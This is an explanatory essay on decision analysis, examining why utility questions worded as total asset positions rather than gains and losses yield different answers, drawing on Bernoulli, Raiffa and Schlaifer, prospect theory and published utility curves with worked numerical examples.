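# Asset Positions or Gains and Losses: How the Wording of Utility Questions Changes the Answers

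## What does a utility question ask, and why can it be put in two ways?

Utility elicitation measures a person's attitude to risk. A decision analyst asks the person to compare gambles with sure amounts of money, and uses the answers to infer a utility function, which is a numerical scale for outcomes. The analyst can then apply the scale to choices too complicated to judge intuitively, such as whether a firm should pay for a risky research project. Howard Raiffa, Robert Schlaifer and John Pratt at Harvard and Ronald Howard at Stanford led the effort to build a discipline on this idea in the 1960s, according to Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004), *Decision Analysis in Management Science*. The discipline is mainly prescriptive, which means its main purpose is to help real people decide better. It draws on normative theory, which defines ideally rational choice, and on descriptive research into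 how people actually choose.

An analyst can describe the money in a utility question as the total a person would own after each outcome, or as the amount each outcome would add to or take from her present holdings. Anyone who knows those holdings can convert one description into the other by adding or subtracting them. Yet the two descriptions produce different answers, as Raiffa told the statistician Stephen Fienberg (2008) in *The Early Statistical Years*. Raiffa and Schlaifer settled on asking about totals. The difference is a problem for the standard theory of choice under risk, which, as analysts usually apply it, implies that the answers should be the same.

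### Expected utility

That theory is expected utility. Suppose an option leads to outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

A person who follows the theory picks the option for which this number is highest.

The idea grew out of an objection to a simpler rule, that a gamble is worth its average payoff in money. Daniel Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, first published in Latin in 1738, imagined a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying nothing or 20,000 ducats. The average payoff is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the poor man would not be foolish to sell the ticket for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. The ticket is the same for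 both men, so its value must depend on the holder's circumstances. Bernoulli proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what the person already has. If x is wealth and y is utility, then dy = b dx/x for some constant b, and adding up these small steps gives a logarithmic curve.

Bernoulli assumed his utility curve, but in 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive one from a person's own choices. They laid down axioms for preferences among gambles, for instance that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If a person's preferences satisfy all the axioms, she acts as though she were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Utility in this sense summarises her preferences, including those among risky options. It need not measure pleasure, and she need not be able to find it by introspection.

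Her preferences determine her utility function except for its zero point and its unit. Adding the same number to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, leaves all comparisons between options unchanged. Temperature scales are similar, since Celsius and Fahrenheit put zero in different places and use degrees of different sizes.

Other changes can affect which choice is best, even when they keep the outcomes in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has an example with a 60% chance of rain. If getting wet has a utility of 0, carrying an umbrella 5, and walking dry with free hands 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with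 4. The middle outcome was halfway between worst and best on the first scale, but is only a third of the way up on the second. An analyst has to find out these relative distances.

For money, attitudes to risk show up in the shape of the utility curve. On a logarithmic curve, going from $50,000 to $60,000 adds about 0.182 to utility, but going from $60,000 to $70,000 adds only about 0.154. Someone with this curve who has $60,000 will turn down a 50-50 chance of winning or losing $10,000, because she would lose more utility from the fall than she would gain from the rise. In general, a person whose curve is concave, meaning that it rises less and less steeply, prefers getting a gamble's average payoff for sure to taking the gamble, and economists call her risk averse. A person whose curve is convex, meaning that it rises more and more steeply, prefers the gamble. Expected utility theory represents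 attitudes to risk only through the curve's shape, so an analyst who misjudges the curvature will also misjudge the person's attitude to risk.

### How a few answers trace the curve

Take a person with assets of $50,000 and logarithmic utility, and offer her an even chance of ending with $50,000 or with $70,000. Her certainty equivalent is the sure amount that she finds exactly as good as the gamble. Call it c. Its utility must equal the gamble's expected utility:

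ln c = ½ ln 50,000 + ½ ln 70,000

This makes c the square root of 50,000 × 70,000, or about $59,161. The average payoff is $60,000, so she would give up about $839 of it to avoid the risk.

An analyst knows only her answer, $59,161, and has to work back to the curve without knowing that it is logarithmic. In *Choice Under Uncertainty*, Machina (1990) describes one procedure for this, the fractile method. The origin and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, so the analyst can set the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and that of the best at 1. An even chance of the two then has an expected utility of ½. Its certainty equivalent, $59,161, must have the same utility, so u(59,161) = ½ is one point on the curve.

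The analyst can now use that answer as a prize and ask about an even chance of $50,000 or $59,161. If she is consistent, she will name about $54,388, which has a utility of ¼. For an even chance of $59,161 or $70,000, she should name $64,353, which has a utility of ¾. These three answers and the two fixed ends give five points, and he can keep halving the gaps for as long as she is willing to answer. The method needs few questions, but each later question is built from an earlier answer, so a distortion in the first answer carries through to the rest.

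Another way is to hold the sure amount fixed and ask for a probability. The analyst offers a choice between $60,000 for certain and a gamble that ends at $70,000 with probability p and at $50,000 otherwise, then asks what p would make the two equally good. The answer is her probability equivalent. On the 0-to-1 scale, the gamble's expected utility is p, so her answer is also the utility of $60,000. For the logarithmic curve, it is ln(60/50) divided by ln(70/50), or about 0.54. A risk-neutral person would say 0.50. Smith and von Winterfeldt note that if people followed expected utility, asking for certainty equivalents or probability equivalents would produce identical utilities.

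### The same gamble in assets and in increments

All the amounts so far have been asset positions, meaning the total the person would own after an outcome, under some stated definition of assets. The analyst could instead have used increments, which are the changes that outcomes make to the person's present position. Because she now has $50,000, the gamble that leaves her with $50,000 or $70,000 is an even chance of gaining $0 or $20,000.

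Write w for her present assets and x for an increment, and let u take total assets as its input. An outcome that changes her assets by x leaves her with w + x, so its utility is u(w + x). Let g be the sure gain that she finds as good as the gamble. Then

u(w + g) = ½u(w + 0) + ½u(w + 20,000)

With w at $50,000, the right-hand side is the gamble's expected utility from before, so w + g must be $59,161 and g must be $9,161. For any utility curve over total assets, not only the logarithm, the certainty equivalent in increments is the certainty equivalent in assets minus w. Her other answers shift in the same way, from $54,388 to $4,388 and from $64,353 to $14,353. The probability equivalent stays the same. A sure gain of $10,000 should match a 54% chance of gaining $20,000, just as $60,000 in total matched a 54% chance of $70,000.

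Bernoulli's rule already included the conversion. He told the reader to add each gain to the fortune already possessed, take what is now called the geometric mean of the results, and then subtract the original fortune. The rule gives $59,161 before the subtraction and $9,161 after it.

Later writers often make the same step in passing. Machina values a coin-tossing game that pays $1 if heads first comes up on the first toss, $2 if on the second, $4 if on the third, and so on without limit. He states the prizes as winnings, adds the player's initial wealth to each one inside the utility function, and reports the game's value as a sure gain of about $9 for a player with logarithmic utility and initial wealth of $50,000.

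Wakker (2005) notes in *Formalizing reference dependence and initial wealth in Rabin's calibration theorem* that if we add an amount to a person's initial wealth and subtract it from every outcome of every gamble, her preferences should not change, because every final position is the same. This is also why analysts can leave initial wealth, w, out of their notation. As long as w is constant, each increment x corresponds to exactly one final position, so writing U(x) for u(w + x) only relabels the horizontal axis.

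The answer to a question about gains depends on w even when the notation omits it. If someone with the same logarithmic curve but only $5,000 is asked about gaining $0 or $20,000, the certainty equivalent drops to about $6,180. With $500,000, it rises to about $9,902. Bernoulli's poor man and rich man differ in the same way. On his curve, the ticket holder should accept 9,000 ducats for the ticket if his other wealth is below 40,500 ducats, and refuse if he has more. So an answer in increments describes a person at one level of wealth, and an analyst who wants to use it at another level needs to know how wealthy the person was when she gave it.

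### What has to be true for the answers to match

The two wordings are algebraically equivalent, but they are equivalent for a real person only if she knows her current wealth, w, adds it to each gain or loss, and cares only about the total.

It is not obvious what w should include. Wakker takes initial wealth to be a certain and constant sum of money, which simplifies the mathematics, but few people own only that. Bernoulli counted as wealth anything that could help to satisfy a want, and thought that for most people the largest part was their capacity to earn. By his reckoning, a beggar who would not give up begging for less than 100 ducats was worth 100 ducats. The definition affects the certainty equivalent. If the person in the example also counts a further $50,000 in her house, hers for the same $20,000 gamble rises from $9,161 to about $9,545. An analyst who asks in asset positions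 therefore has to say which assets he means, while one who asks in increments leaves her to supply w herself, which she may not do.

Adding w to the outcomes before judging them is called asset integration. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1984) doubted that people normally do it. They wrote that decision analysts customarily represent a $20 bet on a coin as a choice between present wealth W and an even chance of W + $20 or W − $20. They found this psychologically unrealistic for small stakes, because people think of such outcomes as gains and losses. Their doubt was about how people behave, and they also held that a rational person's preferences should not change with how the options are described, a requirement they called invariance.

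Caring only about total wealth is also a substantive assumption, and it does not follow from the axioms of expected utility. In *Comments on the Risk and Time Preferences in Economics*, Rubinstein points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern did not specify whether the prizes in their gambles are final wealth or changes in wealth. To move between the two, one has to assume that a person with wealth w prefers one gamble on changes in wealth to another exactly when she prefers the first to the second after w is added to every outcome. Rubinstein thinks that most economists who apply the theory assume this and that textbooks are vague about it.

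Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, build on the same observation. They treat "expected utility of terminal wealth" and "expected utility of income" as two models within one theory, where income means the change in wealth. In one of their examples, a gain of y dollars has a utility of y to the power 0.9, for gains of a dollar or more. Someone with that function would value an even chance of gaining $0 or $20,000 the same as a sure gain of about $9,259, whether she had $5,000 or $500,000. Wakker does not count utility of income as part of expected utility, because it lets the level from which a person measures changes vary between choices, which he regards as a major break with the classical model. This disagreement matters little for elicitation, because under either classification the two wordings are sure to agree only if preferences depend on final assets alone.

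The level from which a person counts changes is different from the zero of the utility scale, but the two are easy to confuse, partly because analysts often put them in the same place. Machina's account of the fractile method, for instance, sets U(0) = 0, so that zero money has zero utility. The zero of utility lies on the vertical axis and is arbitrary. In the worked example, the analyst gave $50,000 a utility of 0, whereas the plain logarithm gives it about 10.82, and the certainty equivalent is $59,161 either way. Similarly, adding 100 to every utility in Cox and Sadiraj's function leaves the certainty equivalent at $9,259. The zero of money lies on the horizontal axis, and moving it leaves the answer unchanged only if we add w back before applying the function. If a person with Cox and Sadiraj's function hears the gamble as $50,000 or $70,000 and applies the function directly to those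 totals, her certainty equivalent becomes about $59,916, which is a gain of $9,916.

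## Why did Raiffa and Schlaifer ask about asset positions?

Raiffa and Schlaifer came to the wording of utility questions through statistics. They wanted to make statistics useful to business managers, which meant asking managers and engineers for judgements that sample data could not supply.

Raiffa was a mathematician who had taught statistics at Columbia University. In 1957 he took a joint post at Harvard, in the new statistics department and the Business School. He planned to spend most of his time among the statisticians, but he became absorbed in the Business School's teaching cases, as Raiffa (2002) recalled in *Decision Analysis*, a short memoir of the field. Most of the cases described real decisions with several uncertainties at once, and he felt he had the wrong tools for them.

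He also met Schlaifer there. Schlaifer was a classical historian and Greek scholar by training, and had studied no mathematics beyond one semester of calculus. He took over the statistics course when the Business School's only statistician retired. He read the standard authorities, decided that they did not address a manager's main problem, how to act under uncertainty, and worked out his own approach from scratch. It relied on subjective probabilities, numbers expressing how likely a particular person thinks an event is. Raiffa became his mathematics tutor. Raiffa told Fienberg that he used to teach Schlaifer some linear algebra in the morning, and Schlaifer would show him how to apply it in the afternoon.

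Many statisticians disliked subjective probabilities because two competent people could give different ones. Raiffa's colleagues at Columbia had thought such judgements had no place in a science. Even statisticians who accepted the idea in principle doubted that real experts would supply the numbers. So Raiffa, Schlaifer and some of their students asked experts for their probabilities. Many were design engineers and marketing specialists from DuPont and Ford, and they were quite willing to answer.

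Jack Grayson's doctoral thesis on oil drilling widened the work. Grayson, a finance student, was studying how independent oil prospectors made decisions. Under Raiffa's influence, he also asked how they should make them, including how they should form syndicates to share risks. The best way to share risks depends on a prospector's attitude to risk, and therefore on his utility function. A prospector who cared only about average payoffs would have no reason to give up part of a good prospect merely to reduce his risk.

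Raiffa and Schlaifer began to think of themselves more as decision analysts than as statisticians. From 1961 to 1964 they ran a weekly seminar on decisions under uncertainty, and they put aside an essentially finished 900-page statistics textbook because they had lost interest in the kind of problem it treated. In 1964 they and their colleague John Pratt published a paper that derived utility and subjective probability from a single set of axioms. Raiffa's former student Keeney wrote in *Remembering Howard Raiffa* (2016) that the paper provided a practical basis for a theory that could guide decisions. Analysts could now use the axioms to justify calculating with a person's utilities, but they still had to ask the person questions to find out what those utilities were.

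### "Zero illusions"

Raiffa and Schlaifer convinced themselves that they should ask about asset positions because increments invited "all kinds of zero illusions". Raiffa explained this in a conversation with Fienberg before an audience at Carnegie Mellon University in April 2000. In 1963, he said, he and Schlaifer had been learning to elicit both probabilities and utilities, and had realised that the form of the question was crucial. For example, people's answers in increments differed from their answers in asset positions. An analyst who gets two utility functions from one person cannot use both in the same calculation, so they had to decide which set of answers to use.

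Raiffa did not define the phrase or give an example before moving on to overconfident experts, and it does not seem to have become a standard term. The most natural reading is that a question about gains and losses makes people treat their present position as zero, and they then react to being above or below it in ways they would not if they were comparing totals. But "all kinds" suggests that he had more than one distortion in mind. He may also have meant, for example, that people who hear an outcome described as zero forget that they would still own everything they own now.

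Calling the effect an illusion assumes that the answers about gains and losses are the wrong ones. If a person's preferences depend only on her final assets, two sets of answers that disagree cannot both be accurate, but the disagreement does not show which set is wrong. Asking about asset positions could also distort the answers. In a 1988 book chapter, *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, Raiffa, Tversky and the Harvard decision theorist David Bell wrote that people do not distinguish well between large numbers, so that $20,000 sounds a lot like $25,000. Stating a question in terms of total assets makes every number in it larger, at least for someone who is not in debt. It could therefore make people too indifferent to the amounts at stake, even as it removes the temptation to treat the present position as special.

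### Calibration

Raiffa gave a different account in his 2002 memoir, where he wrote that experts "calibrated better" when he and his colleagues asked about assets than when they asked about incremental amounts of money.

People are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probability judgements imply. Suppose an engineer estimates the costs of 100 components. She gives a range for each, judging that the true cost has a one-in-four chance of being below it and a one-in-four chance of being above it. If she is well calibrated, about 50 of the true costs should fall inside her ranges. Raiffa recalled that the experts' ranges contained only about a third of the true values, which means that the experts were overconfident. He gave no such figure for the comparison between assets and increments, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

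Nobody can check a utility in this way. Suppose a woman with $50,000 tells an analyst that an even chance of gaining $0 or $20,000 is worth a sure gain of $8,000 to her. A week later, she tells him that an even chance of ending with $50,000 or $70,000 is as good as ending with $59,000 for sure. The gambles are the same, but her answers differ by $1,000. If she takes the gamble, neither winning nor losing will refute either answer. The analyst can point out that her answers conflict, but no later event will show which one was right.

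So even taken at face value, the memoir supports asking about assets only when the analyst wants a probability. To extend the finding to utilities, we would have to assume that increments cause similar trouble in both kinds of question. This is possible. A marketing specialist who has to forecast the change in next year's revenue might treat no change as the natural answer and give too narrow a range around it. But this explanation is a guess, and Raiffa did not propose it. He may also have been compressing several years of work into a few lines, and combined a lesson about utilities with one about probabilities.

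The two accounts also differ on the date and the remedy. In the conversation, Raiffa placed the discovery in about 1963, after he and Schlaifer had turned from statistics to decision analysis. In the memoir, he placed the fieldwork between 1958 and 1961, while they were still writing their first statistics book together. He said in the conversation that they chose one wording, but in the memoir that they learned to tell the experts to expect some inconsistency, ask both ways, and then discuss the conflicts openly so that the experts would think harder. An analyst could combine the two remedies by asking in both forms and relying on the answers about assets when the conflict persists, but Raiffa did not say whether they did this.

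Both accounts are recollections of events about forty years earlier, and neither includes data. Raiffa did not report how many people they asked, what the questions were, or how far apart the answers were. He begins the memoir with the words "I am no historian" and admits that he gets into trouble whenever he tries to be one. I expect he is right about the main point, since two practitioners who asked these questions for years would probably notice if the answers changed with the wording. His recollections are much weaker evidence about how large the effect was or what caused it.

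### From a research finding to a teaching rule

By the 1980s, according to Bell and colleagues, Harvard Business School instructors insisted on final asset positions because students who worked in increments would fall for a "cognitive illusion". The phrase is close to "zero illusions", but its meaning is clearer here because Bell and colleagues had just described people as averse to losses, cautious about outcomes above a reference point and willing to take risks below it.

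They then questioned the rule, asking whether it is right to force students who feel one way about a choice to think another way. They answered, "That cannot be right." They preferred to make students aware of the tendencies that made their answers inconsistent, and let them decide whether to revise the answers or live with the anomaly. They were much less tolerant of inconsistent probabilities, which they regarded as errors that an analyst should monitor and correct. Inconsistent utilities could also come from poor thinking, but could equally mean that the analyst was using an unsuitable framework or had left out something that mattered to the person. This position is much more cautious than Raiffa's remark to Fienberg, although he made that remark twelve years later.

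Raiffa had also described a way of getting people to reconsider a choice between losses. In his chapter of the conference volume *Plural Rationality and Interactive Decision Processes* (Grauer, Thompson and Wierzbicki, 1985), he discussed a choice between losing $3,000 for certain and taking an 80% chance of losing $4,000. Most people choose the gamble, although its average loss is $3,200. Raiffa suggested imagining that you had already accepted the sure loss, then asking whether you would risk another $1,000 for a 20% chance of getting the $3,000 back. He believed that many people would have second thoughts.

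In asset positions, someone who starts with $50,000 chooses between $47,000 for certain and a gamble that leaves her with $46,000 four times in five and $50,000 otherwise. Raiffa's question still describes changes, but it counts them from $47,000, so the gamble becomes a possible loss of $1,000 or gain of $3,000. If people change their minds, this is evidence that the starting point matters, but they might give yet another answer when comparing totals.

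Raiffa also thought that some people could have good reasons to keep gambling. A loss of $3,000 might already rule out the new car a woman has been saving for, so losing another $1,000 would make little difference. Her utility curve over total assets would then be steep near the price of the car and flatter below it. Restating the question in asset positions should not change her mind, because her choice did not come from confusion about the zero point.

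He was not sure that the teaching had a lasting effect, either. He wrote that he and his colleagues "indoctrinate" their students in utility theory, and he expected the students to answer consistently if tested in the course that taught it. But he suspected that they would be inconsistent if they met the same problems, lightly disguised, in a marketing or finance course.

### Schlaifer's end positions

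Schlaifer's 1969 textbook, *Analysis of Decisions under Uncertainty*, gives a procedure for working in asset positions. The analyst first chooses an evaluation date, on which he will compare the possible results. He then calculates the decision maker's net liquid assets on that date at every end position. Net liquid assets are roughly cash and whatever can quickly become cash, less debts. An end position is the situation at the tip of one branch of a decision tree, a diagram of the possible choices and chance events. If the end positions also differ in other assets, such as machinery, the analyst prices the differences and includes them. He asks for certainty equivalents only after doing this.

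An invented case shows why the order matters. The owner of a small firm has $400,000 in net liquid assets. She can spend $150,000 on a machine that would give her an even chance of winning a $300,000 contract. On the evaluation date, a year from now, she will have $550,000 if she buys the machine and wins, $250,000 if she buys it and loses, and $400,000 if she does nothing. With logarithmic utility, her certainty equivalent for the gamble is about $370,800, so she should do nothing.

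However, if she buys the machine, she will still own it on the evaluation date. If it is then worth $60,000 to her, the two end positions become $610,000 and $310,000, the certainty equivalent rises to about $434,900, and she should buy. Similarly, if the customer will pay only after the evaluation date, the analyst has to value the unpaid bill as another asset. Otherwise, winning the contract will look no better than losing it.

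Expressed in increments, the purchase is an even chance of gaining $210,000 or losing $90,000. The calculation is no harder, but the owner now has to weigh a loss against a gain, and Raiffa expected that comparison to produce illusions.

Bell and colleagues described the same kind of bookkeeping for decision trees. The analyst adds up the payments along each path and enters the total at the end. Two gains of $500 and a loss of $200 followed by a gain of $1,200 both total $1,000, so the analyst treats the two paths alike. People who react to each payment as it arrives may value them differently.

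Schlaifer's Dupont example gives a reason to care about end positions that has nothing to do with illusions. Dupont has an uninsured plant and a gamble that will pay either $100,000 or $300,000. The gamble is worth $199,000 to Dupont if the plant is intact, but only $150,000 if it has burned down. Assuming the two payments are equally likely, the average is $200,000, so Dupont would give up $1,000 to avoid the risk if the plant is intact and $50,000 if it has burned down.

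Logarithmic utility gives a rough idea of how much wealth would have to change to produce these values, though Schlaifer's figures need not come from such a curve. Let w be Dupont's assets before the gamble and g the sure gain that is just as good, both in thousands of dollars. Then

(w + g)² = (w + 100)(w + 300)

If g is 199, w is about 4,800, so Dupont has $4.8 million in assets. If g is 150, w is −75, so Dupont is $75,000 in debt, and the gamble would leave Dupont with either $25,000 or $225,000. On this curve, the fire would have to destroy about $4.9 million of wealth to lower g from 199 to 150.

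A question about gains and losses would have the same wording before and after the fire. If the analyst asked it while the plant was standing, then used the answer in a branch of the decision tree where the plant burns down, he would overvalue the gamble by $49,000. When the question is put in terms of asset positions, the gambles before and after the fire have visibly different outcomes, and a single utility function can cover both.

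Increments could also describe the whole outcome, if the analyst counted the loss of the plant as one of them. So the Dupont example is a warning against leaving out part of the outcome, and it applies even to someone who adds up her assets perfectly. Raiffa's objection was that increments can mislead people even when the question leaves nothing out. Schlaifer's point follows from the theory if utility depends on total assets, but Raiffa's is a claim about how people respond, so it needs evidence from their answers.

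## How can the zero in a question change the answer?

Someone who can add perfectly well may still give two different answers about the same gamble, so Raiffa's "zero illusions" need an explanation other than bad arithmetic. The best-known candidate comes from prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose under risk. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) presents a later version of the theory that divides a choice into two phases, framing and valuation. A person first forms a picture of the options and their outcomes, then puts a value on each option as she has pictured it.

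A person sets the zero when she frames the question. If an analyst asks her about winning or losing $10,000, his wording suggests her present wealth as the zero, or reference point, from which she counts gains and losses. She codes each outcome as a distance above or below that level, then values gains by one rule and losses by another. If different wording leads her to count from another level, some gains may become losses, or the reverse, and she then values them by the other rule. The analyst sees only her final answer, so he cannot tell which level she used.

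### Two rules that meet at zero

Tversky and Kahneman wrote the two rules as a single value function. If x is the change from the reference point, then

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

λ represents loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. When the two exponents are equal, a λ of 2 makes a loss count twice as much as an equal gain. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984 that most people in a sample of undergraduates refused to stake $10 on a coin toss if they stood to win less than $30.

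Exponents below 1 represent diminishing sensitivity: a change matters less the further it is from the reference point. Going from a gain of $100 to a gain of $200 feels like a bigger change than going from $1,100 to $1,200, and the same is true of losses. The value function is therefore concave for gains, which favours caution, and convex for losses, which favours risk. Bernoulli's logarithmic curve also flattens, but with distance from having nothing, while the value function flattens in both directions from wherever the person puts the zero.

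Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers from the choices of 25 graduate students. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25.

The same students also answered some questions that tested the importance of zero more directly. In one, they compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning a larger amount, and the experimenters looked for the amount that would make the gambles equally good. The median student wanted a prize of $112, $62 more than in the first gamble, to make up for the extra $30 loss. Tversky and Kahneman then raised all the fixed amounts by $70, so that nobody could lose anything, and the students wanted only $29 more to make up for the same $30 difference.

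Someone with a smooth utility curve over total assets should ask for about $62 both times, because an extra $70 should make almost no difference to her. In a similar pair of questions with larger amounts, the extra winnings fell from about 2.0 times the extra loss to about 1.35 times, so some of the asymmetry remained. The sample was small and the students' pay did not depend on their choices, but I find it hard to see what besides the zero could have produced such a large change.

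### One gamble and three zeros

Take a woman with $50,000 who values a gain of x at x and a loss of x at −2x. This leaves out diminishing sensitivity to keep the arithmetic simple. The analyst asks her about an even chance of winning or losing $10,000. Its value to her is

½(10,000) + ½(−20,000) = −5,000

A sure loss of $2,500 has the same value, so her certainty equivalent is −$2,500. The analyst adds her present assets and records $47,500.

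Now suppose that he first tells her to count from $40,000, and describes the gamble as an even chance of adding nothing or $20,000. The final positions are still $40,000 and $60,000, but neither outcome is now a loss. The gamble has a value of 10,000, the same as a sure gain of $10,000, so she answers $50,000 in total assets. If she had logarithmic utility over total assets, she would answer about $48,990 with either wording.

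The table adds a third zero, at $60,000, and shows what her answers would be if she had Tversky and Kahneman's median values instead.

| She counts from | Outcomes as she codes them | Answer if losses count double | Answer with Tversky and Kahneman's medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | gain $0 or $20,000 | $50,000 | $47,480 |
| $50,000 | lose or gain $10,000 | $47,500 | $47,770 |
| $60,000 | lose $0 or $20,000 | $50,000 | $51,850 |

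The last column includes diminishing sensitivity and decision weights, which prospect theory uses in place of probabilities. With the median estimates, an even chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.42, and an even chance of a loss about 0.45. These features make her cautious about a gamble with only gains, so moving the zero from $50,000 to $40,000 now lowers her answer by about $290 instead of raising it. Moving the zero to $60,000 raises her answer by about $4,080, and she now values the gamble above its average payoff.

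These figures extrapolate from gambles of a few hundred dollars to much larger stakes, so I would not rely on their exact size. But they show that an analyst cannot correct for the zero with a fixed allowance for loss aversion, because the direction of the error depends on where the person put the zero and on which features of her value function matter most.

### What the analyst would wrongly infer

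Suppose the woman counts losses double and the analyst uses the fractile method, wording every question as gains or losses from $50,000. He sets the utility of $40,000 at 0 and that of $60,000 at 1, so her first answer gives $47,500 a utility of ½. He then asks about an even chance of losing $10,000 or $2,500. Both outcomes are losses, so she names their average, a loss of $6,250, and he gives $43,750 a utility of ¼. For an even chance of losing $2,500 or gaining $10,000, she names a gain of $2,500, so he gives $52,500 a utility of ¾.

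She is indifferent to risk when all the outcomes are gains, and also when they are all losses. All her caution comes from a single corner in her utility curve at $50,000. But the five points look like an ordinary concave curve when plotted against total assets, so the analyst could easily draw a smooth line through them, miss the corner, and wrongly conclude that she dislikes risk at every level of wealth.

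The mistake grows when he applies the curve to larger stakes. Economists often measure the caution in a curve by its relative risk aversion, which is 1 for a logarithmic curve. A curve with constant relative risk aversion would need a value of about 2.5 to produce her first answer. On that curve, an even chance of gaining $100,000 or nothing is worth a sure gain of a little over $20,000 to someone with $50,000. She would value the gamble at $50,000, so the analyst might advise her to sell it for less than half of what it is worth to her. Matthew Rabin later turned this kind of extrapolation into a general theorem about total-wealth curves.

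If the analyst had told her to count from $40,000 throughout, her answers would have been $50,000, $45,000 and $55,000. He would have drawn a straight line and concluded that she did not mind risk.

### Three distortions that the phrase could cover

Raiffa's phrase fits at least three distortions, including the corner in the value function. Raiffa never made such a division, so this one is a reconstruction.

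The distortion in the worked example is a kink at no change. It affects gambles that could leave the person either above or below the zero. An analyst can look for it in one sitting by shifting a gamble so that all its outcomes fall on one side of the zero, as Tversky and Kahneman did. If a woman wants a large premium for a possible loss of $30 but almost none for a gain that is $30 smaller, ordinary curvature over total assets is a poor explanation.

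A person could also use the same curve for changes at every level of wealth, even if the curve has no kink. An analyst could make this mistake in Schlaifer's Dupont example, but here the person makes it herself. If she thinks only about winning or losing $10,000, she may give the same answer whether she has $50,000 or $500,000.

But she could give a constant answer even after considering her wealth, because some people may dislike a given gamble equally at every level of wealth. An exponential utility curve over total assets represents this attitude exactly, and the two wordings should still agree for those people. To find out whether she is neglecting her wealth, the analyst could remind her of it and see whether she wants to change her answer.

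The third distortion is neglect of other assets and risks. Suppose a farmer will end the year with $40,000 if the summer is dry and $60,000 if it is wet, and the two are equally likely. Someone offers her a bet that pays $10,000 if the summer is dry and costs her $10,000 if it is wet. Taken by itself, the bet is the gamble from the worked example, and if she counts losses double she would pay $2,500 to avoid it. Together with her crop, the bet guarantees her $50,000. If she has logarithmic utility over total assets, she should be willing to pay about $1,010 for the bet.

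Phrasing the questions in terms of asset positions should reduce all three distortions, but it accounts for the crop only if the analyst knows about it and includes it in the totals. Kahneman and Tversky doubted that people could intuitively combine separate risks like these, even in simple problems.

A break at zero may reflect real effects of gaining or losing rather than confusion. Harvey (1986), in *A Prescriptive Model for Averse-Prone Risk Attitudes*, considered a person who feels proud of any gain and embarrassed by any loss, or whose employer judges her by whether she gains or loses. He treated these effects as a fixed monetary reward added to every gain and a fixed monetary penalty added to every loss.

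In his example, a mildly cautious person values a 25% chance of gaining $1,000 at $245, so she prefers it to a sure $240. A reward of only $7 reverses her choice, because she always gets the reward with the sure gain but only one time in four with the gamble. A penalty of $21 is enough to make her prefer a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750, because the gamble gives her a chance to avoid the penalty. If the pride and embarrassment matter to her, an analyst who restates everything in total assets will leave out part of the outcome.

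### Customary wealth and two-piece curves

The idea of measuring utility from the present position is older than prospect theory. In 1728, ten years before Bernoulli's paper, the mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested that the utility of a gain might be proportional to its square root. *Two-Piece von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions* (Fishburn and Kochenberger, 1978) mentions his proposal in a short history of such utility functions. In 1948, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage proposed a curve with a convex stretch between two concave ones to explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

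Harry Markowitz revised their curve in 1952, measuring outcomes from what he called customary wealth and putting one of the curve's bends there. On his account, people take risks when gains are small or losses are large, and avoid them when gains are large or losses are small. He based this on little more than a survey of middle-income colleagues, according to an article from the operations research society INFORMS (2024). Scholten and Read later tested his account in *Anomalies to Markowitz's Hypothesis* and found that most people followed his pattern for gains but split into groups with different patterns for losses.

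Customary wealth could differ from present wealth. Someone who won $10,000 yesterday might still measure gains and losses from their wealth before the win. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020), in *Searching for the Reference Point*, quote Markowitz, who said a formula for such cases would be convenient and then admitted, "But I do not have such a rule and formula."

Fishburn and Kochenberger looked for the bend in 30 utility curves that other researchers had published. Ten came from Grayson's study of oil prospectors. The others belonged to 13 businessmen, three chemical-industry investors, two contractors, a grain farmer and a college professor. For each curve, Fishburn and Kochenberger picked by eye the point where its shape seemed to change, called it the target, and fitted separate functions above and below it.

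Of the 28 utility curves whose curvature could be judged on both sides of the target, 13 were convex below it and concave above it, the shape that prospect theory implies. Only three were concave on both sides, the shape they would all have if everyone disliked risk at every level of outcome, as economists often assumed. Utility was also steeper below the target, with a median slope about 4.8 times the slope above.

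I think these curves are good evidence that a single smooth concave function is often a poor summary of people's answers about increments. They are weaker evidence about the size of the kink. Some people had given only two or three answers below the target, and the researchers had chosen the targets after looking at the curves. Their two methods of estimating the steepness gave essentially uncorrelated results for individual people. The original questions were about changes in money or rates of return, so nobody knows whether the bends would have disappeared if the same people had answered in total assets.

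Seven of the 30 targets were not at zero change. Four of Grayson's prospectors had targets at a loss, perhaps because they saw some losses as a normal cost of drilling. The three chemical-industry investors had targets at a 20% return, so a project that returned 15% may have felt like a failure to them even though it made money.

### Where do people put the zero?

The zero a person uses therefore depends on both the wording of the question and what the person already has in mind. A manager may see a cost of $90,000 as a saving of $10,000 if his budget is $100,000, but as an overrun if it is $80,000. Asking about asset positions does not remove this problem. A woman who needs $60,000 for a deposit on a house may treat that amount as her zero even if the analyst never mentions a gain or a loss.

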